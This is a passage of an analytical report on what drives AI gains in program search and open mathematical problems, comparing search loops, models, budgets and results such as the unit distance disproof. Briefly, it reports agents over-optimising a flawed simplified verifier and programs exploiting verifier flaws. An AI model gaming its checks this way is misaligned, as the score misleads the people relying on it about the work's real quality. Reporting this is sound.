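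ShinkaEvolve's 150-sample run cost about $12, roughly 100 times less than FunSearch's run of 2 million samples. This saving is much smaller than the roughly 13,000-fold drop in the number of programs because each ShinkaEvolve sample cost more than 100 times as much. The systems were also solving different problems. ShinkaEvolve was packing 26 circles into a square to make the sum of their radii as large as possible.

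ShinkaEvolve's prompt for this problem also included the best known total and advice on how to approach it. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, found that ShinkaEvolve reached its published result in all three runs with this prompt, but in only one of three with a prompt that contained little expert knowledge.

Sample counts may soon become an even poorer measure of how many trials a model has made. *AgenticEvolve* (2026) notes that these systems normally get each proposal from a single request to a model that cannot run code. Its system instead has an agent experiment with a program before submitting it for scoring, so one sample can contain a series of trials.

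### The same loop with a different model

Researchers can find out how much a better model contributes by changing the model and keeping the loop fixed. In *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness*, Gupta, Lei and colleagues (2026) ran four open models in a loop that, like Hill Sampling, always builds on the best program so far. They used three problems: circle packing, an inequality about functions, and the Heilbronn problem, which asks for an arrangement of points in which the smallest triangle formed by any three is as large as possible. The table gives the best score from each run, averaged over five runs.

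| Model | Attempts per run | Heilbronn | Circle packing | Inequality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1,600 | 24.5% | 78.4% | 95.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 1,600 | 56.1% | 93.6% | 96.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 320 | 91.3% | 98.6% | 96.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 160 | 89.8% | 97.6% | 94.3% |

The two Qwen models are the fairest comparison, because they are similar in size and had the same number of attempts. The newer one scored about 32 points higher on Heilbronn and 15 points higher on circle packing, but less than a point higher on the inequality, where the older model already did well. GPT-OSS-20B did better still with a fifth as many attempts, although it is much larger.

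Changing the loop usually made less difference. Gupta, Lei and colleagues tested 30 versions with more than 3.1 million attempts in total, and none was reliably better than the simple loop across all the models and problems. The full version of OpenEvolve, an open-source system modelled on AlphaEvolve, ranked last. Starting many loops and dropping the weak ones early did help, raising the average score from 84.4% to as much as 85.8%. With Qwen2.5-3B on the Heilbronn problem, it raised the score from 24.5% to about 36%, a gain roughly a third as large as that from switching to the newer Qwen model.

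Better models probably account for much of the saving since FunSearch, but the evidence is indirect because nobody in these studies ran FunSearch's original loop with a 2026 model.

*LEVI* (2026) argues the opposite, that a better search can replace a larger model. Its system got the best score on six of seven benchmarks at between a third and a seventh of the cost of published runs that used the strongest models. It keeps costs down by sending most requests to small models, but it still calls larger ones when it needs a fundamentally different approach. So LEVI shows that a system can use larger models sparingly, but not that it can do without them.

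A model's ability to improve a solution is also partly separate from its ability to produce a good one on the first try. In *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models through the same loop on eight tasks, with about 300 proposals per run. Models with similar first attempts often finished with very different scores. The best models made frequent small improvements, while weaker ones made an occasional large improvement and then got stuck. How often a model improved on its best result explained about twice as much of the variation in final scores as the quality of its first attempts did.

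That comparison is a little circular, since a run with more improvements tends to end with a higher score. Most of the models were also older and had no reasoning training. But the result fits the arithmetic above, in which the chance of improving on the last version determines how many proposals the loop needs.

Anthropic reports a much larger difference between models on a task of its own, making a piece of training code run faster. It says the speed-up rose from about 3 times with one model to about 52 times with a later one. Running time is easy to measure, so the older model could have had equally good feedback and still achieved far less. But the newer model may also have made more or longer trials, so better proposals may not explain the whole difference.

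### Does an elaborate loop beat plain sampling?

Gideoni and colleagues compared ShinkaEvolve with two much simpler methods on nine mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve paper. Every method used Gemini 2.5 models and had a budget of $20 per problem.

The first simple method asked the model for many separate programs, up to 2,000 per problem, and took the best. This is repeated sampling, as in pass@k, with no feedback to the model. The second method worked in rounds of 20 programs. After each round, it showed the model three random programs that had run successfully, along with their scores, and asked for 20 more. It started over after ten rounds. Neither method favoured high-scoring programs as starting points.

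Plain sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and sampling in rounds did so on six. ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem, so luck may have affected some of these results. All three methods fell far short of AlphaEvolve on the kissing problem, which is to find how many spheres can touch a central sphere of the same size. In 11 dimensions, ShinkaEvolve found 402 and the simple methods found 438, while AlphaEvolve had found 593. AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert knowledge in its prompts.

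The simple methods also did well outside mathematics. When every method could write 50 programs, each simple method beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of ten programming problems that reward good approximate solutions. But in machine-learning competitions, even the simplest method needed some feedback. The first version of a program almost never ran without an error, so Gideoni and colleagues had to let the model read the error messages and debug its code.

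On one problem, a new formulation devised by people improved the result about 20 times as much as search had. The problem concerns a limit on how tightly a function and its Fourier transform can both be concentrated, and a lower number is better. The best known value was 0.3523 before AlphaEvolve, and AlphaEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods all reached 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then let the programs build functions from eight components instead of four and rescaled the components to avoid numerical errors. All three methods they ran then reached 0.3482, still with a $20 budget.

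Beck and colleagues found that keeping the best program can help. They compared Hill Sampling, which does this, with plain sampling on three problems, using open models with 20 to 32 billion parameters and giving both methods the same number of attempts. Hill Sampling was clearly better on circle packing. It also found the best solution to an Erdős problem about overlapping functions, though plain sampling did well on average. The methods did equally well on the third problem, about sums and differences of whole numbers.

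A fairly small model making many attempts can match what larger ones achieve with fewer. With GPT-OSS-20B, Hill Sampling reached a total radius of 2.635983 on circle packing in under five hours, marginally above AlphaEvolve's 2.635863. The run needed 7,168 attempts, in 14 rounds of 512, while ShinkaEvolve had used 150. On the Erdős problem, Beck and colleagues tried showing the model several good programs, maintaining a varied collection of programs, and adding each program's output to the prompt. None of these gave a significant advantage.

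Other comparisons suggest that a loop's value depends on the problem and the model. *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (Sakarvadia, Ciccone and Raffel, 2026) compared 12 loops with plain sampling at equal token budgets. Most of the loops did better at finding a short route through 100 cities, but plain sampling generally did better at circle packing. The circle-packing runs used GPT-OSS-120B, and Beck and colleagues had found the opposite with a smaller model from the same family. A stronger model may need the loop less, although the loops and budgets also differed between the two studies.

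*Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) used Claude Haiku 4.5 to write programs that manage a mobile network, with 64 proposals per run. Plain prompting improved the programs little after the first few attempts, but loops with feedback kept improving them.

Smith's experiment suggests that adding sensible-sounding steps to a loop can fail to improve it. The task was to write programs that find patterns in DNA, and the experiment compared ten versions of a loop with taking the best of 15 fresh attempts by the same model. Seven versions failed to beat the fresh attempts. The most elaborate version made the agent write down hypotheses, predictions and explanations, as a scientist might. It scored lower than the fresh attempts and used seven to eight times as many tokens.

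A minimal loop, which gave the agent little more than the problem, the scoring method and its last attempt, averaged 0.89, compared with 0.85 for the fresh attempts. But this advantage disappeared on a more realistic test, where the minimal loop's best program scored 0.874 and the best fresh attempt scored 0.876. Smith tested only one task and one model, so the result mostly shows that a loop needs to be compared with fresh attempts before anyone concludes that it helps.

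### Where iteration replaces ability and where it stalls

Porting a large program to another programming language is close to an ideal job for repeated trial with feedback. Bun is software for running JavaScript programs, and Anthropic has owned it since December 2025. Its developers say that about 50 parallel workflows ported its 535,496 lines of code to Rust in 11 days, or nearly 1,000 lines a day per workflow. The old program defined what the new one should do, and the work could be split into many small pieces, so no agent had to understand everything at once. Without an older model's attempt at the same port for comparison, we can't tell how much of this success came from repeated trial.

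Small steps and exact scoring also helped Bhan, Raghuraman and colleagues (2026) in *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search*. They wanted to place as many ones as possible in a grid without any three rows and three columns meeting only in ones. A computer can count the ones and check this rule exactly. Their search determined the maximum for three grid sizes, including 116 ones in an 11 by 21 grid, and cost less than $30 per size.

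Even here, iteration didn't fully replace ability. Bhan and colleagues found that cheap models could write a good basic program, but the last improvements required stronger models. They didn't test this in a controlled experiment, but we would expect it if improvements get harder to find as the program gets better.

Loops can also get stuck early. Sakarvadia and colleagues found that the proposals became more alike as a run went on, probably because the model kept seeing its own earlier solutions. Methods for keeping them varied didn't reliably help, but spending part of the budget on independent attempts and starting the loop from the best of them improved three established systems by 2% to 21%. In the experiments by Gupta, Lei and colleagues, a run's score at the halfway point predicted its final score well.

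A loop with a bad verifier can make a program worse while its score rises. Smith's agents received scores from a simplified test. In one run, the program's score on the more realistic test rose from 0.816 to 0.844, then fell to 0.699 as the agent kept optimising for the simplified one. Beck and colleagues had to strengthen their verifiers after programs exploited flaws in them.

Random errors in the score cause a similar problem, because the loop tends to keep whatever scored well by luck. Gideoni and colleagues used several search methods to design harnesses for competition mathematics, scoring each design on only 90 answers. The accuracy of the winning designs fell by more than 10% on the next year's questions, and they did worse than asking the model several times and taking the most common answer. The accuracy of that method fell by only about 5%, so harder questions explain only part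 of the winning designs' drop.

More trials also don't help if the search is confined to the wrong range. On the problem about sums and differences, Hill Sampling reached only 96% of AlphaEvolve's score, and the other methods got no further. Their starting program searched only whole numbers below 250, while the best known solutions use numbers that can run into the millions. Beck and colleagues then removed the starting program, told the model roughly what the known solution looked like, and switched to GPT-OSS-20B, and the new run reached 99%. Because they changed the model at the same time, we can't tell how much the hint helped, but it gave the model information that people already had and the earlier runs had failed to find.

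## Do the new mathematical results come from insight or from trying combinations?

The best-documented results combine ideas that mathematicians already had. But there are far too many possible combinations for a system to have found these results by blind trial, so the systems must be fairly good at choosing what to try. They can also pursue ideas that a person would dismiss as a waste of time.

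According to the brute-force explanation, models solve open problems by combining known techniques in ways nobody had tried, until one combination happens to work. A specialist knows a few areas of mathematics well, while a model has read about nearly every standard technique. A thousand techniques form about 500,000 pairs. A mathematician who tested one pair a day would need almost 1,400 years to test them all, but 1,000 agents that each tested one a minute would need a little over eight hours.

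Trying combinations becomes a weaker explanation as a solution needs more parts. A thousand techniques form 166 million sets of three and 41 billion sets of four, and each technique can be used in many ways. The system also has to recognise a combination that works, which is much harder for a proof than for a numerical bound that a computer can score.

### Points at distance one

In May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved a famous conjecture by Erdős. He had asked in 1946 how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), nine mathematicians present a simplified version of the proof and each comment on it. The model produced the mathematics in one go, and people then used Codex to improve the presentation.

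In a square grid with a spacing of one unit, each point away from the edge has four neighbours at distance one. Erdős gave each point more neighbours by choosing a longer distance. A point far enough from the edge has 12 others at distance 5, because 25 equals both 5² + 0² and 3² + 4². It has 24 others at distance √325, because 325 is a sum of two squares in three ways. Shrinking the grid then makes the chosen distance one unit.

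This gives about n^(1 + c/log log n) pairs, where c is a constant, so the exponent approaches 1 as n grows. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could make the number of pairs grow as fast as a fixed power of n above 1, such as n^1.01. OpenAI's model showed that some arrangements do. In the example that Alon and colleagues work out, the power exceeds 1 by only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸.

The new construction generalises the grid. A grid point with coordinates a and b corresponds to the number a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. Some primes split into two factors among these numbers. For example, 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i), and dividing the first factor by the second gives (3 + 4i)/5, which has length 1. Different choices between the two factors of each such prime give different steps of length 1. Erdős in effect got more steps by using more primes, but the additional primes are larger and need a larger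 grid.

The numbers a + bi belong to a number field, a system in which you write each number using a fixed count of ordinary fractions. That count is the field's degree, which is 2 here (a and b). OpenAI's model kept the primes fixed and used fields of higher and higher degree, where the same prime splits into more pairs of factors. There are 1,024 ways to take one factor from each of 10 pairs, and over a million with 20 pairs.

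The number of points also grows exponentially with the degree, so the number of steps grows as a fixed power of the number of points, n. If each extra pair of factors multiplied the points by 1,000 and the steps by 2, the number of steps would always be about n^0.1. Other properties of the fields could cancel this gain, but number theorists already knew how to build fields in which those properties are limited.

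### Why people had missed it

Will Sawin, one of the nine, explains that the obvious generalisation, replacing Erdős's number field with any other single field, gives the same bound. This failure is misleading because it gives no sign that the choice of field matters. Jacob Tsimerman had briefly looked for a counterexample using many fields of limited degree. He considered letting the degree grow, but found it "a very scary dynamic" that often doesn't work out.

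Bloom lists four conditions that a good mathematician would have had to meet to find the construction:

1. They were spending significant time on the unit distance conjecture.
2. They were seriously trying to disprove it, although Erdős had often said he believed it.
3. They thought other number fields were promising enough to justify a long exploration.
4. They knew enough class field theory, a specialised part of number theory, to recognise that existing results could supply the fields they needed.

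If one mathematician in ten met each condition, and the conditions were independent, only one in 10,000 would meet all four. None of the conditions requires a new technique. Melanie Matchett Wood, another of the nine, believes that a group with the right expertise could have found the counterexample a month earlier, in about the time the nine spent studying the model's solution. But nobody had a reason to assemble that group.

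This supports the combination account, but the model does not seem to have tried ideas at random. Arul Shankar, who read its chain of thought, reports that it went quickly through ideas from many areas, mostly looking for a counterexample. Once it reached the crucial idea, it worked methodically towards the proof. Its chain of thought included the idea that the enormous degree of some examples might be "not just an annoyance but a source of possible counterexamples", which is a fairly good reason for trying something. Liu adds that Anthropic soon reported a slightly weaker disproof that Claude Mythos had found independently, which makes a single lucky run a less likely explanation.

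### Gowers's measure of difficulty

When the mathematician Timothy Gowers first heard about the result, he thought the model had proved the conjecture. He spent the evening adjusting to the possibility that mathematicians would soon no longer be needed. The next morning, he learned that the model had disproved the conjecture, which he describes as a big relief.

He was relieved because a proof had seemed to require a major new idea. Larry Guth and Nets Katz had solved a closely related Erdős problem, about the number of different distances between points, by bringing unexpected tools into the field. Their tools solved many further problems but not this one. He could, however, imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying lots of things and getting lucky, though he doesn't claim that this is what happened.

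The unit distance result also doesn't fit that description very well. In July, the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Claude Fable 5 found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a single explicit formula that a computer can check. By contrast, the unit distance counterexample is an infinite family of arrangements whose advantage over n points is far too small to detect by counting. The model had to prove that the family works, so the difference between a proof and a counterexample is smaller here than it sounds.

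Gowers proposes measuring the difficulty of a proof by the hints an expert would need to reconstruct it. If the hints take k bits to write down and the expert then needs time t to finish, the difficulty is roughly

2^k + t

The first term is there because an expert without the hints could try every possible sequence of k bits. At one combination a second, a computer would take 17 minutes to try all 1,024 combinations of 10 bits and about 35,000 years to try the roughly 1.1 trillion combinations of 40 bits. Even 10,000 computers would need three and a half years to search the 40-bit combinations.

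A longer hint saves the expert work but is harder to find by search. Suppose an expert needs 5,000 steps to finish after a 10-bit hint and only 100 after a 20-bit hint. If trying one combination also counts as a step, the total is about 6,000 steps with the 10-bit hint and over a million with the 20-bit hint, so the shorter hint gives the better estimate of difficulty.

Gowers sketches three hints that could lead an expert to the unit distance proof. The first is to look for a counterexample. He counts this as more than one bit, even though the only alternative is to look for a proof, because it would surprise an expert. If the expert gives the conjecture a 5% chance of being false, the hint carries about 4.3 bits. The second hint leads the expert to generalise Erdős's grid. The third, which came from Sawin, is to try fields of increasing degree while keeping the primes small. The expert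 might need more hints after that, but Gowers thinks the hints would be fairly short in total, because many of the ideas were already in the literature.

He gives no figure, but he suspects that Guth and Katz's proof would need a much longer hint, because several of its ideas had no obvious connection to the problem. Adding 30 bits to a hint means a blind search must cover about a billion times as many combinations. AI systems could therefore be very good at problems with short hints and still be nowhere near finding a proof like Guth and Katz's.

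Gowers nevertheless thinks a plateau is unlikely. He expects AI systems to soon solve many problems that are hard to dismiss in hindsight as easier than people had thought. Even if progress stalls, he thinks people will probably find it very difficult to compete, because proofs that need long hints are hard for people to find too.

### An easier problem in January

*Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) describes the first Erdős problem that mathematicians regarded as fully solved by an AI system working autonomously. GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle, Harmonic's theorem-proving system, solved it in January 2026. The problem asks how far a + b can exceed n when a! × b! divides n! × (a + b − n)!, where n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. The systems showed that the excess can be close to any chosen multiple of log n for infinitely many values of n.

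The method closely resembles earlier work by Erdős and Carl Pomerance on similar divisibility questions. The proof counts the carries when a number is doubled, and shows that some numbers produce enough carries for every relevant prime at once. The new argument lets the range of numbers grow with log n, whereas Pomerance had kept it fixed. After seeing the argument, Pomerance extended his own work and obtained similar results.

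An expert would probably have needed only a very short hint, perhaps just to revisit Pomerance's method. Liu calls the problem open but minor. The unit distance problem was much harder, and far more people had tried to solve it, but both solutions extend existing methods.

### Tests that count the failures

Announced successes are weak evidence of how well a system chooses, because companies rarely announce failures. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, tested ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three academic harnesses on ten problems from current research. As in the project's first round, the contributors had kept their proofs unpublished. About 30 experts refereed the answers without knowing which system had written them. On seven of the ten problems, at least one system's answer passed.

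The passing answers included both kinds of work. Three systems solved Problem 2 by translating a proof that its author had published for a similar problem. Several answers reused his terms and labels without citing him. On Problems 3, 5 and 9, systems found arguments that differed from the human ones. The new approach to Problem 5, which concerns equations with random disturbances, impressed the referees. No system made substantial progress on Problem 4, which came from Guth.

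These ten problems had known solutions of at most eight pages, which excludes many of the hardest proofs. They also weren't the easiest available. When the contributors ran preliminary tests on several strong models with a 30-minute limit, the models solved none of them.

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested models on 68 unsolved conjectures that Bloom chose as especially interesting and difficult. The models had to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Each model had one attempt at each conjecture, with a budget of $300 and the same harness and offline library of papers. GPT-6 Astra solved two conjectures, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

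Epoch AI gave Astra further attempts, some with larger budgets or different settings. Across all attempts, Astra solved five of the 68, at a total cost of over $220,000.

| Problem | What Astra showed | Successful attempts | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sets whose subsets all have different sums can be packed more tightly than Erdős believed | 2 of 4 | $405 to $1,384 |
| 74 | Networks that are close enough to two-colourable never need more than three colours | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
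| 126 | The sums of pairs from n numbers involve at least roughly √n different primes | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | A network with enough links contains every tree of a given size | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Every fractional growth rate from 1 up to 2 occurs in a standard problem about forbidden networks | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra's repeated successes on problems 74 and 126 are hard to explain as luck. It solved them in all ten attempts, always for less than $300, while the other four models failed in all eight of theirs. So Astra had some ability that they lacked, though part of it may have been skill at writing proofs in Lean. The comparison is also imperfect because the settings varied in Astra's additional attempts and $300 doesn't buy the same amount of computation from every model.

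Adamczewski and Bloom think Astra's six solutions to problem 74 contain three distinct arguments, and its four solutions to problem 126 also contain three. So Astra wasn't finding the same rare combination every time. These problems may have had several fairly short solutions that people had overlooked. Bloom describes the arguments for both as elementary, and the proof for problem 548, a conjecture that had been open since 1962, as surprisingly short and elegant.

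Epoch AI gave Astra two to five attempts at each of 56 of the remaining 63 conjectures, 172 attempts in total, and none succeeded. If those conjectures need hints even 20 bits longer, a blind search would have to cover about a million times as many combinations, so a few more attempts would hardly help.

Three of Astra's five results are proofs, which weakens the idea that AI systems mainly find counterexamples. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (Jin, Ke and Sui, 2026) also found more claimed proofs than disproofs. It surveyed mathematics papers posted between March and August 2026 whose authors disclosed substantial help from AI, and counted 329 named open problems claimed as proved and 181 claimed as disproved. A language model extracted these figures from the authors' descriptions, and many of the problems may be minor.

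### What has survived checking?

OpenAI's largest claims are harder to assess than these tests. On 1 August, it released Astra's results on ten open problems, each with a Lean proof. According to Liu, researchers in the field said key ideas may have come from their own unpublished work, in which case some of the insight would be theirs.

In September, OpenAI claimed that its system had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven $1 million Millennium Prize Problems. The Navier–Stokes equations describe the motion of fluids, and the problem is whether a smooth flow can reach infinite speed in a finite time. The system's answer is that it can, if a smooth external force acts on the fluid. According to Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?*, OpenAI says this settles two of the statements in the official version of the problem.

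The proof comes with about 230,000 lines of Lean. Liu writes that mathematicians dispute whether the formal statement matches the informal one, and notes that the result doesn't cover fluids without an external force. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas, which OpenAI denied. In November, the two posted their own AI-assisted proof for the case without a force, which nobody had independently checked as of Liu's notes that month.

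Of the famous results, the Navier-Stokes one comes closest to brute force because its search was so large. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reports that about 10,000 agents wrote roughly 130 billion tokens. If testing one combination of ideas took 10,000 tokens, they could have tested 13 million combinations, or just under 24 bits. A blind search through 40 bits would need about 85,000 times as many tokens. So even this search had to be selective, unless the necessary hints were quite short.

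On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts that an internal model had produced from about 4,000 problems. They are grouped into 372 families of related results. OpenAI withdrew three the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others. By late November, about 42% of the main results had Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable, but also expects some errors, possibly serious.

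Most of the checking remains to be done for the rest. Liu's group ran its own checking agent on 11 of OpenAI's manuscripts and reports mistakes in all of them, though not necessarily serious ones. The number theorist Kevin Buzzard looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and found only seven relevant, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

The 372 families from 4,000 problems suggest a success rate of very roughly 9%, if most of the results hold up. But this rate means little without the list of failures, which Sutherland has asked OpenAI to publish. Several mathematicians also suspect that the model came up with some of the questions itself. A system that picks its own questions can pick ones it is likely to answer, although finding good questions is also valuable.

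The strongest support for Gowers's bet came on 20 November, when Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with Claude. The hypothesis, from 1859, describes how the prime numbers are distributed. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified the statement and the proof as correct the next day.

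Gowers's reason for relief no longer applies here, because this is a proof of a conjecture that generations of mathematicians had tried to prove. Claude found it with help from Alpöge, who directed the project towards a promising approach and says that Claude far outpaced him near the end. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes the Oxford mathematician James Maynard as saying that no human fully understands the proof yet.

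Until someone does, nobody can say how long a hint an expert would have needed. We can't infer it from the proof's 17 million lines of Lean, since a few good choices can lead to an enormous amount of routine work.

### Choosing what to try

Mathematicians also combine known ideas. Adamczewski and Bloom note that solutions to open problems often do this, and that experts can take a long time to decide whether a proof contains a significant new idea. The unit distance proof would still be a combination if a person had found it, and Gowers says he would have recommended it for a leading journal without hesitation. Whether a result combines known ideas therefore doesn't distinguish people from machines, though the number of combinations a system had to try before it found the right one might.

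Suppose a proof requires 20 decisions, with four options at each. A system that chooses at random has to search through 4²⁰ combinations (40 bits). A system that makes each decision correctly 90% of the time needs only about eight attempts on average, for the same reason that more reliable steps help so much on long tasks. Both systems only combine known options, but most people would say the second has insight into the problem.

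OpenAI's figures suggest that its model does much better than random search. The company says its average published result took about as much computation as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. At one combination a second, three hours is enough to try 10,800 combinations, or between 13 and 14 bits. A hundred attempts in parallel would add less than seven bits. Either the model chose well or the solutions needed only short hints, and the long list of problems makes short hints more likely. Daniel Litt, another of the nine mathematicians, observes that the best autonomous results have come from going through lists of problems and solving some of them. This method tends to find the problems that were easier than people believed.

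More ideas are also worth trying when each attempt takes less time. Suppose each idea has a 1% chance of working and takes an expert three months to explore. A success would take 25 years on average, so a sensible expert wouldn't try them. If a model needs only three hours per idea, a success takes 300 hours on average. The model can then succeed where people didn't try, even if its judgement is no better than theirs. Bloom's second and third conditions describe this kind of decision.

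How efficiently a model chooses what to try is hard to measure from outside. Gowers sees no obvious sign in the chain of thought that the model explores possible hints much less efficiently than people do, but he suspects a lot of thinking may go on behind each written step. If so, counting the ideas a model writes down could miss much of its search. Cost is easier to measure, but it varies a great deal with luck. The most expensive of Astra's six solutions to problem 74 cost nearly six times as much as the cheapest, though all six came from the same model.

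## Which experiments would tell the explanations apart?

The most useful experiment would run an old and a new model, each in both an old and a new set-up, at equal cost. Nobody seems to have published a full version for long programming tasks or open mathematical problems. The closest tests suggest that old models gain something from better harnesses and larger budgets but stay well behind newer models.

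### Five tests

Suppose a 2024 agent fails to fix most of 100 bugs like the double charge, and a 2026 agent fixes most of them. Researchers could run five experiments to see how much of the improvement remains under different conditions. In the table, "search tools" let an agent search the web and other documents. Without the verifier, the agent can't run the tests, but the researchers still use them to grade its final answer.

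| If the gain comes from | Old model, today's harness and budget | New model, one short attempt | Search tools off | Verifier removed | Task outside the trained fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A better model | Still mostly fails | Still far ahead of the old model | Loses little | Loses little | Gain carries over if the ability is general |
| Longer thinking | Catches up if it can use the extra tokens | Gain mostly disappears | Loses little | Loses little | Gain remains on problems that reward deliberation |
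| Trial with feedback | Mostly catches up | Gain mostly disappears | Loses little | Gain mostly disappears | Gain remains only where good checks exist |
| More information | Mostly catches up | Gain remains if the request includes the facts | Gain mostly disappears | Loses little | Gain remains where good records exist |
| Many combinations | Catches up after enough attempts | Gain mostly disappears | Loses little if it knows the methods | Agent can't pick out its successes | Gain remains where there are many known methods and a clear test |

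If the old model still failed with today's harness and budget, that would be evidence that the ideas work now because models improved. If it succeeded, any of the other four explanations could be right. Removing the verifier should hurt an agent that relies on feedback or on trying many combinations much more than one that relies on long thinking or good information. To separate feedback from combinations, researchers could let the agent make 100 attempts without seeing any results, then keep one that passes the tests. If this worked as well as showing it each result, the agent wouldn't need to learn from its attempts.

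An old model's failure could also be misleading if nobody trained it to use a long chain of thought or an error message, because a larger budget would then help only the new model. The improvement would require both the new model and the larger budget, and researchers can detect this only by testing each model with both budgets.

### Old and new models in old and new set-ups

Here the set-up means everything around the model, including the harness, budget, tools and information. The success rates in this table are invented.

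| | Old set-up | New set-up |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 10% | 20% |
| New model | 40% | 80% |

The total gain is 70 points. If we change the model first, it adds 30 points and the set-up then adds 40. If we change the set-up first, it adds 10 points and the model then adds 60. Averaged over the two orders, the model adds 45 points and the set-up 25.

The new set-up adds 10 points to the old model's score and 40 to the new model's. The 30-point difference is the interaction, the part of the gain that appears only when both the model and the set-up change. Averaging splits it equally between them.

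The size of the interaction depends on how we measure improvement. The new set-up raises the old model's success rate from 10% to 20% and the new model's from 40% to 80%. In percentage points, the old model's gain would take the new model only to 50%, so the interaction accounts for the other 30 points. A log-odds scale treats gains as equal if they multiply the odds (the success rate divided by the failure rate) by the same factor. The old model's odds rise from 1/9 to 1/4, a factor of 2.25. The same factor would take the new model from 40% to 60%, so the interaction accounts for only 20 points. If we compare ratios of success rates, there is no interaction, because the new set-up doubles both models' rates. It is therefore safest to report all four success rates.

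The choice of scale also affects which models appear to benefit most from a harness. If a harness adds 1 to every model's log-odds of success, a model at 2% rises to 5%, one at 50% to 73%, and one at 98% to 99%. The middle model gains the most percentage points, even though all three gain equally in log-odds. This could explain why *Workflows vs Agents for Code Translation* (2025) found that an agent framework helped mid-sized models most.

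In *Harness Leverage Across Model Size*, Wang and Huang (2026) tested five harnesses with four small models and couldn't determine whether harnesses matter more or less as models grow. Scores near zero made the effect of the harness seem to rise with model size, and scores near the maximum made it seem to fall.

Interactions can also be negative. The leaderboard scores that Hu and colleagues collected for SWE-bench Verified complete a small grid:

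| | mini-SWE-agent | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.8% | 66.4% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 64.9% | 70.4% |

Averaged over the two orders in which the changes can be made, the newer model adds 8.1 points and the richer harness adds 9.5. Their gains when made alone sum to 25.7 points, but together they add only 17.6, so each partly substitutes for the other. The models are only about three months apart, and the scores come from a public leaderboard rather than a controlled experiment.

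*MedicalHarness* (2026) instead splits the variation in scores into parts due to the model, the harness, their interaction and differences between repeated runs. On the invented grid, this method would attribute 70% of the variation to the model, 22% to the set-up and 8% to the interaction, while the averages above give the model 64% of the gain. The results differ because variance squares each effect, so large effects count for more.

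Zhang, Xu and colleagues consider a two-by-two grid the minimum for a valid comparison, with task order, grading, stopping rules and other conditions held constant. The comparison also needs many runs. Even with 100 independent runs for each combination, the 95% interval for the invented 30-point interaction would be about 14 to 46 points.

To separate all five explanations, researchers would have to vary the model, the length of thinking, the feedback, the information and the number of attempts. With an old and a new version of each, that makes 32 combinations. At 500 runs per combination and $10 per run, the experiment would cost $160,000.

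Removing one part at a time from the new agent would require testing only six combinations, but it could miss the effect of parts that can substitute for each other. If either good tests or long thinking is enough for a repair, removing just one of them does no harm, so both look useless.

### What does equal cost mean?

An old model may be cheap enough to make up for a low success rate with more attempts. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that both models use 100,000 tokens per attempt. The old model succeeds 10% of the time, and each attempt costs 10 cents and takes 10 minutes. The new one succeeds 40% of the time, at $1 and 20 minutes per attempt. If a perfect verifier picks out any correct attempt, these are the chances of success:

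| Budget | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 65% | 40% |
| 1 million tokens | 65% | 99% |
| 20 minutes, one attempt at a time | 19% | 40% |

The old model outperforms the new one when both have the same amount of money to spend, but does worse when both have the same number of tokens or the same amount of time. It could also do better in the same amount of time if it made many attempts in parallel. Without a verifier, the extra attempts wouldn't help, and the old model would do worse on all three budgets.

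A newer model can also be cheaper to run. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's page *Claude Code* lists results on CORE-Bench Hard, whose 45 tasks require an agent to reproduce a paper's results from its code and data. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 77.8% for $87, while Claude Opus 4.1 solved 42.2% for $332. That is about $2.50 and $17.50 per solved task, so giving both models the same budget would widen the gap.

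Even with the same model and time limit, costs can differ a lot between harnesses. In *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026) gave several harnesses 24 hours for each of several machine-learning competitions. Their own harness, Malena, runs the model in one long session. With the open model GLM-5.2, Malena used about as many input and output tokens as another harness, AiScientist, but its estimated model fees were $12.12 per run, compared with $1.95 for AiScientist.

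Malena's session resends its whole history at every turn, so its cost accumulates even at the discounted price for repeated text. Renting the graphics card for 24 hours costs another $24 to $85. Including the rental reduces the cost ratio from about 6 to 1.4 or less, so researchers also have to decide which costs to count.

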